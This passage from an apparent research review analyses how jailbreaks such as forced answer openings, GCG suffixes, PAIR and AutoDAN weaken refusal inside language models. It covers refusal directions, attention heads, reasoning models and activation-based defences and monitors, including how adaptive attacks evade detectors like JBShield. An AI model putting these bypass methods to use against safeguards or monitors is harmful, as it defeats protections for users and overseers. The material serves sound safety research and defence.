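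A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Many jailbreaks could interfere with different steps, such as attention to the request or recognition of harm, but still weaken the same signal just before the answer. That would explain why vectors from one type of jailbreak can stop another, and why the prompts' representations are more alike at the last token than their wording would suggest. The acceptance direction would then be useful for measuring how close a model is to answering, but not for working out how a particular jailbreak had its effect.

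## What happens after the model starts to answer

Lin and colleagues measured the acceptance direction before the model had written a word, but a jailbreak can also depend on what happens afterwards. The extreme case is a forced opening, where the attacker supplies the first words of the answer. These words come after the prompt, so they can't change how the model represents it. In Lin and colleagues' notation, h(x) equals h(x₀) and the displacement score s(x) is zero.

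In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) made chat models continue from the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and refusal of AdvBench requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. A jailbreak can therefore succeed without moving the prompt along the acceptance direction.

The hypothesis is hard to rescue by counting the forced words as part of the input and measuring at the last of them, because the representation there depends heavily on what the words are about. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tracked the projection on a harmfulness direction at the start of the answer in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model. The projection was 2.80 when the model was about to refuse and 0.22 after a forced agreeing opening. But a low projection at that point does not show that a jailbreak has worked. A forced opening on a harmless topic lowered it further, to −0.11,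 and none of the resulting answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the attack.

### Why the first words matter so much

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* attributes the weakness to training that mainly changes how answers begin. The researchers took a set of harmful answers and compared a chat model with its base model, the version before chat and safety training, at each position k:

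Dₖ = Σ pₖ(w) ln[pₖ(w) / qₖ(w)]

Here pₖ(w) is the probability the chat model gives token w, given the request and the answer so far, and qₖ(w) is the base model's probability for the same token. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If both models give the same probabilities, it is zero.

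For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the chat model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

Conversely, when the researchers made the Llama-2-7B base model begin with a stock refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Text that starts with a refusal usually goes on refusing, so a model can appear safe if training changes only its first words. Ordinary safety training puts little pressure on the model to learn more. People who write example answers don't begin by giving harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

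*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, also reports that safety training changes early positions most. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond, and in that model the changes from training are spread across the assessment. Other developers have trained models to break off harmful answers partway through. When Zhang and colleagues started Gemma-2-9B's response with 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the ordinary chat model refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets, while a version trained to break off harmful answers refused 47% to 61% of the time.

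A model that is partway through a harmful answer can still be made to recognise the harm. Zhang and colleagues inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers, and most well-aligned models then refused more than 95% of the time. A linear probe at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, and consistently outperformed a probe at the last ordinary token. The probe could draw on the harmful answer as well as the request, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm at the outset. The refusals are more informative, because they fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal forms at the post-instruction tokens and suggest that models have learned to refuse mainly at that point in the template.

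### Where a forced opening takes effect

Kwon, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, looked for the point at which refusal fails. Most of the experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Kwon also ran some checks on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a forced opening cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 1.00 to 0.03. A harm probe at the last token of the prompt scored the requests that the model answered at 0.975 on average, compared with 0.055 for harmless ones. The forced opening comes after that token, so it could not have changed these scores. So the model complied with requests it represented as clearly harmful. Refusal also fell on the larger models, from 0.98 to 0.24 at 7 billion parameters and from 1.00 to 0.15 at 14 billion.

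Kwon counted refusals by phrase matching, but checked a sample of 50 outputs more closely. Of the 48 without a refusal phrase, 45 contained harmful material.

With a less committal opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. The sample is small, but it suggests that the harm signal still influences whether the model refuses unless the opening is strong enough to override it.

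Kwon then tried to restore refusal by editing representations during the answer. Replacing the whole vector at the start of the answer with the average vector for harmful prompts restored refusal every time. But replacing it with the average for harmless prompts did too, so the edit had probably just disrupted the continuation.

A more specific test added only the harm direction. Adding it over the first half of the answer brought refusal back to 42%, about the same as adding it over the whole answer (41%). Adding it over the second half brought refusal to only 6%, even at double strength. In a related run over the whole answer, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size restored 14% on average. Individual random directions restored between 0% and 60%, so part of the effect comes from general disturbance.

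The difference between the halves is hard to interpret because the first half consists of both the forced words and about seven tokens that the model wrote itself. When Kwon edited only the model's own tokens, refusal never rose above 3%. The edit has to include the forced words, and extending it over the next few tokens strengthens the effect.

A richer edit restored refusal more often. Kwon averaged the model's state early in its answers, both when it was refusing and when it was under the attack, and added the difference between the two averages to new attacked runs. Kwon computed the difference from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others, where it restored refusal 74% of the time. A random vector of the same size never did. On Phi-3-mini, a model from a different family, the difference restored refusal 69% of the time and a random vector 2%.

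The edit seems to restore refusal mainly for harmful requests, since the refusal rate on harmless ones rose only from 12% to 18%. The refusing state came from runs in which the model was writing a refusal, so the vector might have carried only the words of a refusal, but in that case the model would have refused harmless requests as well.

### Ordinary continuation or a disabled safeguard

A forced opening could work because it suppresses a safety mechanism or because the model just continues the text in front of it. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the forced words. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when the block removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention later in the answer had almost no effect.

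The same block reduced the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25% in the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, which has no safety training and therefore no safeguard to suppress. The share stayed at 64% in the control. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. The opening keeps models with and without safety training on the harmful answer in much the same way, which makes ordinary continuation a better explanation than a suppressed safeguard.

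Safety training does make the model more likely to turn to refusal when the block makes the original continuation less likely. The chat model shifted about eight times as large a share of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. But the block restored only 24% of refusals, so the opening must also act through something other than attention from these tokens. For example, the model computes its first new token from the last forced word, and the block doesn't affect that step.

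### Following a jailbreak through the answer

Most jailbreaks change the prompt, so they could act both before and during the answer. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) followed seven kinds of attack through the answers of five Llama and Vicuna models. It used probes to test whether a representation looked safe or harmful, and measured the activity of a few attention heads that push most strongly towards words of refusal or agreement.

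The table shows the activity of one refusal head and one agreement head in Llama-2-7b. A value of 1 is the normal level on harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompts | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain harmless requests | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (hidden in another task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
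| CodeChameleon (code) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (automatic rewriting) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN (automatic rewriting) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GCG (suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (automatic rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In He et al.'s figures for this model, GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full activity and raised the agreement head, while GPTFuzz and AutoDAN mostly did the reverse. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement. A model can evidently comply while a refusal signal is still active, if a competing signal is strong enough. In Arditi et al.'s suffix experiment on Qwen 1.8B, by contrast, the heads that contributed most to refusal became much less active. The two results needn't conflict, because one head isn't the whole refusal mechanism.

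Across the five models, prompts that the probe scored as safer also shifted these heads more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Some of that correlation is expected because the heads add their output to the same residual stream that the probe reads, and because He and colleagues chose the heads using words associated with the probe's direction.

They also studied answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Before the model began to answer, the prompts that led to these answers scored as much less safe on the probe than other jailbreaks with a similar effect on the heads. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active and the representations were on the refusal side while the model wrote its opening refusal. Both signals then faded, and the model carried out the task. In a DeepInception example, the signals resembled those of a harmless conversation from start to finish.

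These traces are single examples, and they don't show what caused the change. A representation may look like refusal because the model has just written an apology, and stop looking like it when the apology ends. But answers that open with a refusal and then comply are a problem for any measurement taken before the first word, because a prompt's position near the harmful cluster can correctly predict the opening refusal even when the jailbreak goes on to succeed.

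### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether turning refusal on takes the same kind of edit as turning it off, as it would if refusal were a simple switch. The study uses pairs of prompts that ask the same two-option question. One prompt tells the model to answer with a letter, and the other tells it to withhold the answer and refuse. The paired prompts have the same number of tokens, so activation patching can copy representations from either prompt to the other.

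In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe could read the correct letter from the refusing run every time, although the model never gave it. Copying the representation at just the final position from the answering run into the refusing run made the model give the correct answer every time. Copying it from the refusing run into the answering run never produced a refusal. The model still gave the correct letter half the time, as it would by guessing between two letters, so the copy may have erased the model's choice without making it refuse. When Liu and colleagues copied three positions instead of one, the model refused 84% of the time and stopped giving the correct letter.

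The format of the task could explain some of this, since an answer is one letter and a refusal is a different kind of output. As a control, Liu and colleagues told the model to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, and copying a single position then worked in both directions. This rules out a general difficulty in restoring an overridden instruction, but format is still a possible explanation because the wrong letter is also one letter.

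Refusing because of an instruction to withhold a letter may also differ from refusing a harmful request. Liu and colleagues tested a filtered set of harmful prompts and found a similar gap between the two directions in the later layers. They describe the test as a check on selected examples and make no claim about how common the pattern is.

Blocking an answer and producing a coherent refusal seem to be separate steps. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the average activation difference between refusing and answering runs stopped it from answering at a strength of 0.5, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at a strength of 2.

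Kwon's edits fit this pattern. Adding the refusing state at only the first token of the answer restored refusal 13% of the time, compared with 74% when it was added throughout the first half. A small change can start an answer, which the model then continues as usual, but a refusal seems to need support at several positions. Stopping a jailbreak by adding a refusal direction at every token therefore does not simply reverse what the jailbreak did at the last token of the prompt.

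### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought between the prompt and the answer, so a refusal can form or fail at many more points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether the prompt alone determines if a model refuses. For each of 1,946 prompts, they sampled five chains of thought from each of four models, and five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain of thought agreed more closely than answers that shared only the prompt, so the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses.

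Yamaguchi and colleagues then studied 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the outcome was usually settled within the first few sentences. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was settled more gradually. They caution that the models also differ in size, so training may not be the reason for the difference.

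*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the representation of the first reasoning token closely predicts whether the model will refuse. This is compatible with the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues if the outcome is settled early for most prompts but stays open for some, because they deliberately chose prompts where it stays open.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the model's internal state. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused and steered the model away from refusal under different conditions.

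| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

Steering worked much less well with the original reasoning in place than with no reasoning at all. The model had written that reasoning before refusing, and keeping it seems to have made the model more likely to refuse again. Reasoning written under steering, by itself, got the model to answer almost half of the requests. Whether this model refuses therefore depends on both its representations and the text it has already written. The study covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and the 39% is from the layer where steering with fixed reasoning worked best.

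Refusal can fail late even when no jailbreak acts on the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token of the prompt and reasoning. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end the reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as the Qwen3 reasoning model, showed little or no drop.

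The probe's high scores during reasoning are open to doubt because Yin and colleagues trained it on unmatched AdvBench requests and UltraChat conversations, so it may respond to any discussion of a harmful subject. But they also traced the drop in scores to a small number of attention heads. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%, which suggests that something at the end of the reasoning does suppress refusal.

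*First Token Matters* (2026) instead places the main drop at the start of the reasoning, around the first generated token. It measured the projection on a refusal direction, and in one of its models the drop also appeared for harmless requests. The disagreement may come from the different measures. Either way, all of these changes happen after the last token of the prompt, so a measurement at that token can't detect them.

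### Which jailbreaks the direction can explain

A direction measured at the end of the prompt can explain a jailbreak only if the attack changes the prompt and the change takes effect before the first word of the answer. Fiction attacks such as DeepInception are good candidates for this explanation, at least on Llama-2-7b, where the refusal signal is weak from the beginning and stays weak.

Suffix attacks may also work partly by changing how the answer begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that they act mainly through the post-instruction tokens, which come just before the answer, and the usual suffix search selects for an agreeing opening. The model may then comply largely by continuing from that opening. But the opening words can't be the whole explanation, because most suffixes still relied on the post-instruction tokens when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an agreeing phrase themselves.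 The model's state before the answer seems to keep affecting it after it has begun to comply.

The hypothesis doesn't cover forced openings. When an answer refuses and then complies, the direction explains only the refusal. In reasoning models, the direction can at best show whether the model tends toward refusal or compliance before it starts to reason, and for some prompts the reasoning decides the outcome. A forced opening can't hide a harmful request from a detector that examines the prompt, but an attack that rewrites the prompt might.

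Multi-turn conversations are harder to classify. Each answer becomes part of the next prompt, so the model's earlier text could move the next measurement along the acceptance direction. He et al. suggest tracking such attacks turn by turn, but their experiments mainly cover single turns.

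## Evidence from detectors and defences built on these directions

If jailbreaks work by moving prompts along a direction, defenders should be able to stop them by monitoring a prompt's position along it or by keeping that position from shifting. Defences therefore test this explanation, and their failures can show what it leaves out. But a defence may also succeed just by making the model refuse more often, so its effect on harmless requests matters as much as the drop in successful attacks.

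### Two directions as an alarm

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built a detector from two directions. The "toxic concept" points from harmless prompts to harmful ones, so it is roughly the reverse of the acceptance direction. The "jailbreak concept" points from plain harmful prompts to jailbreak prompts, much like a jailbreak vector. To compute each direction, they randomly paired prompts from the two groups, subtracted one prompt's last-token representation from the other's, and found the single direction that best fit all the differences.

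JBShield subtracts the average harmless representation from a new prompt's representation and measures the cosine similarity between the result and the toxic concept. It then subtracts the average harmful representation from the prompt's and compares that result with the jailbreak concept. If both similarities exceed their thresholds, JBShield flags the prompt as a jailbreak, adds the toxic concept to the model's representations and subtracts the jailbreak concept. The size of each edit is the average gap between the two groups along that concept's direction.

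The tests covered nine attacks on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each attack, the researchers calibrated JBShield on 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks. It detected 95% of jailbreaks on average, and its edits cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Either edit alone cut it to 12% or 13%, so strengthening the harm signal worked about as well as reversing the jailbreak's change. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 2%, but JBShield edits only the prompts it flags, so this mainly shows that it rarely flags exam questions.

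The researchers conclude that models detect the harm in jailbreak prompts. As evidence, they compared each attack's prompts with harmless ones to compute a "toxic concept", then checked which words that concept made more likely. On Mistral-7B, the words for GCG and PAIR included "caution" and "warning", but those for an attack that encodes requests in Base64 included "decode". Like other directions computed from unmatched prompts, the concept can reflect differences unrelated to harm.

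In another test, the researchers replaced the harmful request in each of 850 AutoDAN prompts with a harmless one. JBShield still detected the toxic concept in 81% of them on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, compared with 3% to 9% on the other three models. So on those two models, the detector responded mostly to the text around the request.

### Prompts that fit neither group

Attackers who know how a detector works can often defeat it. Derya and Sunar (2026) showed this for JBShield on Llama-3-8B in *Revisiting JBShield*. They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which takes more measurements and needs no jailbreak examples.

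RTV computes a direction at each of three layers by taking the difference in means between 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It then measures the cosine similarity between each layer's direction and that layer's representations of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. Derya and Sunar call each one a refusal direction, but harmless prompts mostly have positive values and harmful prompts negative ones, so these directions point the same way as the acceptance direction.

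The next step measures how unusual the 15 numbers are for each group:

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the prompt's list of numbers and μ is the group's average list. The matrix Σ describes how much each number varies within the group and how the numbers vary together. If each list had only one number, d would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. RTV computes d for the harmless group and the harmful group, and flags the prompt if the smaller value is higher than for 95% of the calibration prompts.

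Suppose harmless prompts average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and harmful ones average −0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A prompt at 0 is four standard deviations from both averages, so RTV would flag it. A detector with a single threshold halfway between the averages would let it through. RTV's design suits Lin and colleagues' measurements on the Llama models, where successful jailbreaks typically stopped about halfway between the harmful and harmless centres.

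The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that each detector caught on Llama-3-8B, with 50 prompts per attack for RTV.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| Handwritten prompts shared online | 91% | 96% |
| Five others, including Base64 and translation into Zulu | 97–100% | 100% |

JBShield had the advantage of examples from every attack. Both detectors did worst on PAIR. In Lin and colleagues' data for this model, PAIR prompts had also moved farthest towards the harmless centre. Derya and Sunar also report that PAIR prompts have representations close to those of harmless prompts.

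The perfect scores on Base64 and Zulu are less informative about refusal, because these prompts differ from the English calibration prompts in many ways and RTV might also flag a harmless message in Zulu. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, like the harmless calibration prompts, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher for other languages or long roleplays.

Attackers who knew exactly how RTV worked succeeded at most 7% of the time, and their attack needed 13 times as many search steps as the one on JBShield. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between suppressing refusal and resembling a harmless prompt. That explanation is doubtful, because moving towards acceptance along their direction should do both. The difficulty more likely comes from having to match 15 related values at once. Derya and Sunar tested only one model and one family of informed attacks, so 7% is not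 an upper limit.

### Signals at the request itself

RTV examines only the end of the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where a refusal signal is strongest. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they copied representations from a question about making a bomb into the same question about making a cake, three layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused.

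Copying the representation of "bomb" caused refusals even in early layers. Copying the next token had little effect in early layers but a very strong effect in the middle layers. The effect then weakened and partly recovered at the last token before the answer. The average over 40 pairs of prompts was similar, with later tokens mattering at deeper layers. The last token, where Lin and colleagues measured, therefore carries some of the refusal signal, but the signal is not strongest there.

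A suffix can't change the representations of the request before it, which suggests a way to detect suffix attacks. Hu and colleagues' detector, SALO, uses the representations of every token from a range of layers. A small network scans patches spanning three layers and two, three or five tokens, and keeps the strongest response to each pattern it has learned. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 prompts and filtered out those marked as jailbreaks.

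The SALO tests used Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The table shows the range of detection rates across the three models.

| Attack | Linear probe | SALO |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 68–97% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 32–99% | 99–100% |
| GCG | 64–83% | 85–97% |

SALO's results are good evidence that a harmful request usually stays detectable inside the model during these attacks. They fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that many jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal in place. Their detector, Latent Guard, relies on this.

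The results are weaker evidence that refusal follows a path across tokens and layers, because detection depended much more on keeping a strong local signal than on following it across positions. On Llama, a version of SALO that examined one position at a time caught 80% of GCG prompts and 98% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 85% and 100% for the full version. But when Hu and colleagues averaged the responses instead of keeping the strongest, detection of AutoDAN fell from 100% to zero.

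A suffix can still interfere with the detector. On Llama, SALO caught 98% of plain harmful requests but only 85% of GCG prompts, probably because the representations of the suffix tokens affected detection.

SALO still caught 84% of prompts that attackers had optimised against it, and only 7% of the attacks produced harmful answers. Some of the prompts that escaped detection had lost their original meaning. Hu and colleagues warn that SALO may miss encoded requests that the model fails to decode, and they have not established which layers to monitor in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

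### Adjusting the push to the prompt

Steering every prompt towards refusal by the same amount can be too weak for some jailbreaks and too strong for harmless requests. AdaSteer, a defence from Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, sets the strength separately for each prompt:

x′ = x + λᵣvᵣ + λₕvₕ

The vector vᵣ is the average representation of harmful requests that the model refuses minus the average for harmful requests that it answers. All these requests are harmful, so vᵣ should mainly reflect refusal. The researchers compute a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless requests that the model answers, so the requests differ in harm but not in whether the model complies. This avoids the overlap between harmfulness and refusal in Lin and colleagues' anchors.

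The strength λᵣ depends on the prompt's position along the refusal direction, and the push towards refusal is generally stronger for prompts farther from it. The strength λₕ increases as a prompt looks more harmless, and vₕ pushes the model back towards answering. According to the published formula, vₕ is a multiple of vᵣ, so both edits move the representation along the same line, and the harmfulness direction helps determine how far.

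On Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks from six of the seven attacks were on average farther from refusal than harmless requests were. On the harmfulness direction, all seven attacks averaged between −26 and −13, while the harmless sets averaged between 6 and 18. The model's representations of the jailbreaks therefore leaned toward compliance but still differed from those of harmless requests. Some of that difference may come from the jailbreak text, which the harmless requests lacked.

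*TERM*, whose plots of scattered jailbreaks appeared earlier, describes a defence with no predefined direction. As the model writes, TERM measures how widely one layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and compares this with the spread at the end of the prompt. A lasting increase raises a control value, C, between 0 and 1. TERM then rescales what the layer adds to the residual stream:

new output = input + ω × update, where ω = 1 − βC

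The constant β sets the sensitivity, and ω can't fall below −1. A negative ω reverses the update, so if ω is −0.5, an update of (2, −4) becomes (−1, 2). This reversal is essential on Llama-3.1-8B, where TERM without negative values of ω stopped only 42% of attacks, barely more than the undefended model's 38%.

*TERM* compares the two defences on the same seven attacks. Each cell shows the share of attacks stopped, then the share of harmless requests refused.

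| Model | No defence | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% / 5.6% | 92% / 2.1% | 97% / 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% / 5.0% | 92% / 8.9% | 98% / 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% / 13.7% | 86% / 7.2% | 89% / 6.8% |

Neither defence harmed general instruction following much. In comparisons with the undefended models, where 50% would be a tie, AdaSteer's answers won 48% to 50% of the time and TERM's won 49% to 52%.

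AdaSteer's results support the view that harmfulness and refusal play separate roles. Without the step that steers the model back towards answering, AdaSteer still stopped about 92% of attacks, but the share of harmless requests that Llama answered fell from 98% to 74%. A refusal direction can therefore stop jailbreaks by itself, but AdaSteer needs the harmfulness measurement to avoid refusing harmless requests. Earlier experiments that subtracted jailbreak vectors to restore refusal had no such safeguard for harmless requests.

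TERM's success shows that a defence can restore refusal without first identifying the refusal direction. On Llama, its edits still moved GCG prompts towards that direction and harmless XSTest prompts away from it. This fits the idea that different internal changes lead to the same signal, but the signal would probably also appear as a by-product whenever a model began to refuse.

A defence's benefit in small models is a poor predictor of its benefit in larger ones. On Qwen3 models, TERM raised the share of attacks stopped from 45% to 87% at 1.7 billion parameters, from 67% to 68% at 8 billion and from 80% to 85% at 32 billion. *AdaSteer* reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *TERM* leaves multi-turn attacks and attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

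### Training a model to refuse without the direction

A model that relies on one direction to refuse is vulnerable to anything that weakens that direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first tested whether jailbreaks exploit this weakness. They collected successful GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. When they reset each prompt's component along the refusal direction to its average for the original harmful requests, nearly all the attacks failed.

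The edit restores only a normal level of refusal, so its success suggests that the jailbreaks, including PAIR, had lowered that level. However, *HARC* found that successful PAIR prompts kept the refusal signal on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different models and measured the direction differently. The edit's success supports a causal role for the direction, but the edit would probably make models refuse harmless requests too, so it isn't a usable defence.

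The training method, ReFAT, simulates the loss of the direction. The researchers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, but remove the refusal component from those requests in a random share of the training runs. The training penalty is

p × L(H − R) + (1 − p) × L(H) + U

During training, the researchers remove the refusal component from the model's representations of harmful requests with some probability. They penalise the model for failing to refuse these requests and for failing to give helpful answers to harmless ones. The model changes during training, so they recompute the refusal direction every four steps. They make no edits when the finished model is in use.

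The table shows attack success rates for the original model, the model after ordinary refusal training on the same data, and the model after ReFAT. In the last column, the attack removes the refusal direction from inside the model.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27 → 28 → 13% | 30 → 29 → 12% | 2 → 1 → 1% | 7 → 7 → 6% | 53 → 51 → 10% |
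| Mistral-7B | 64 → 58 → 17% | 70 → 43 → 22% | 77 → 50 → 29% | 73 → 15 → 7% | 86 → 70 → 21% |
| Gemma-7B | 61 → 55 → 12% | 38 → 30 → 9% | 13 → 12 → 7% | 26 → 10 → 10% | 93 → 44 → 19% |

The middle figures show how much of the improvement came from refusal training alone. This training did little against GCG, so most of the improvement there came from simulating the loss of the direction. Against handwritten jailbreaks, refusal training accounts for most or all of the improvement on Mistral and Gemma.

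The side effects were small. MMLU scores changed by less than one percentage point. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the models answered rose from 97.2% to 97.6% on Llama, but fell from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral and from 89.2% to 88.7% on Gemma. Ordinary refusal training caused the same drop on Mistral.

Part of ReFAT's benefit may come from training a model under any internal disturbance. Yu and colleagues tested a method that doesn't use the refusal direction and instead searches for the change to the input vectors that most encourages harmful answers. It reduced GCG's success rate to between 12% and 20%, close to ReFAT's results, but worked less well than ReFAT against PAIR on all three models. Targeting the refusal direction does give ReFAT some advantage, and ReFAT also needs far less computation.

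Some of the remaining GCG successes on Llama made the model answer in Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied instructions. These attacks might have succeeded because refusal depends on other directions in those contexts, or only because the English prompts give a poor estimate of a shared direction.

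### Probes in deployed models

Developers have also begun to publish work on monitoring the activations of large commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in Gemini. These probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They need much less compute than a second language model would because they use representations Gemini has already computed.

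Early probe designs worked on short prompts but failed on long ones. Averaging scores over all tokens can dilute a harmful passage in a long prompt, and Hu and colleagues' AutoDAN result points to the same problem. A newer design therefore keeps the highest score from any token. In another set-up, the probe handles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large.

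Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. At each token, the probe combines the current representation with a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million passages, labelled to distinguish a harmful request from a refusal that follows it, so the probe's score should fall if the model declines to help.

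With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations, the probe detected 93% of harmful passages, compared with 73% for a language model that read the text. From a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, Alfano and colleagues estimate that the probe would have cut the attacks' success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%, although attackers in a replay can't change their prompts in response to the probe.

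Even a 5% false-alarm rate could be a problem at scale. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the same rates applied, there would be about 54 false alarms for each correct one. Ordinary conversations should trigger fewer alarms than the difficult examples used to set the threshold, but the possible number of false alarms is still a good reason to have a second model check uncertain cases.

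These probes only partly resemble an acceptance direction. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w · x + b, a projection onto a direction w plus a constant. CC++, a monitoring system that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026, uses a linear probe. But w is trained to predict labels, while the acceptance direction is the difference between two averages. The Gemini and Beam probes differ further because they use non-linear networks and read many tokens. Their labels concern misuse rather than refusal, so they are closer to harmfulness detectors. This helps a monitor, because a successful jailbreak may score as acceptable on a refusal direction.

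The findings from small open models only partly carry over to larger models. Beam's results show that harmful use can be detected from the activations of a very large model, but they don't show that jailbreaks work by moving prompts along a direction in it, because a probe can detect misuse however the jailbreak works. The results for JBShield, RTV, SALO, AdaSteer and ReFAT come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and mostly from single prompts rather than long conversations. The weakness against determined attackers seems to carry over, since Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.
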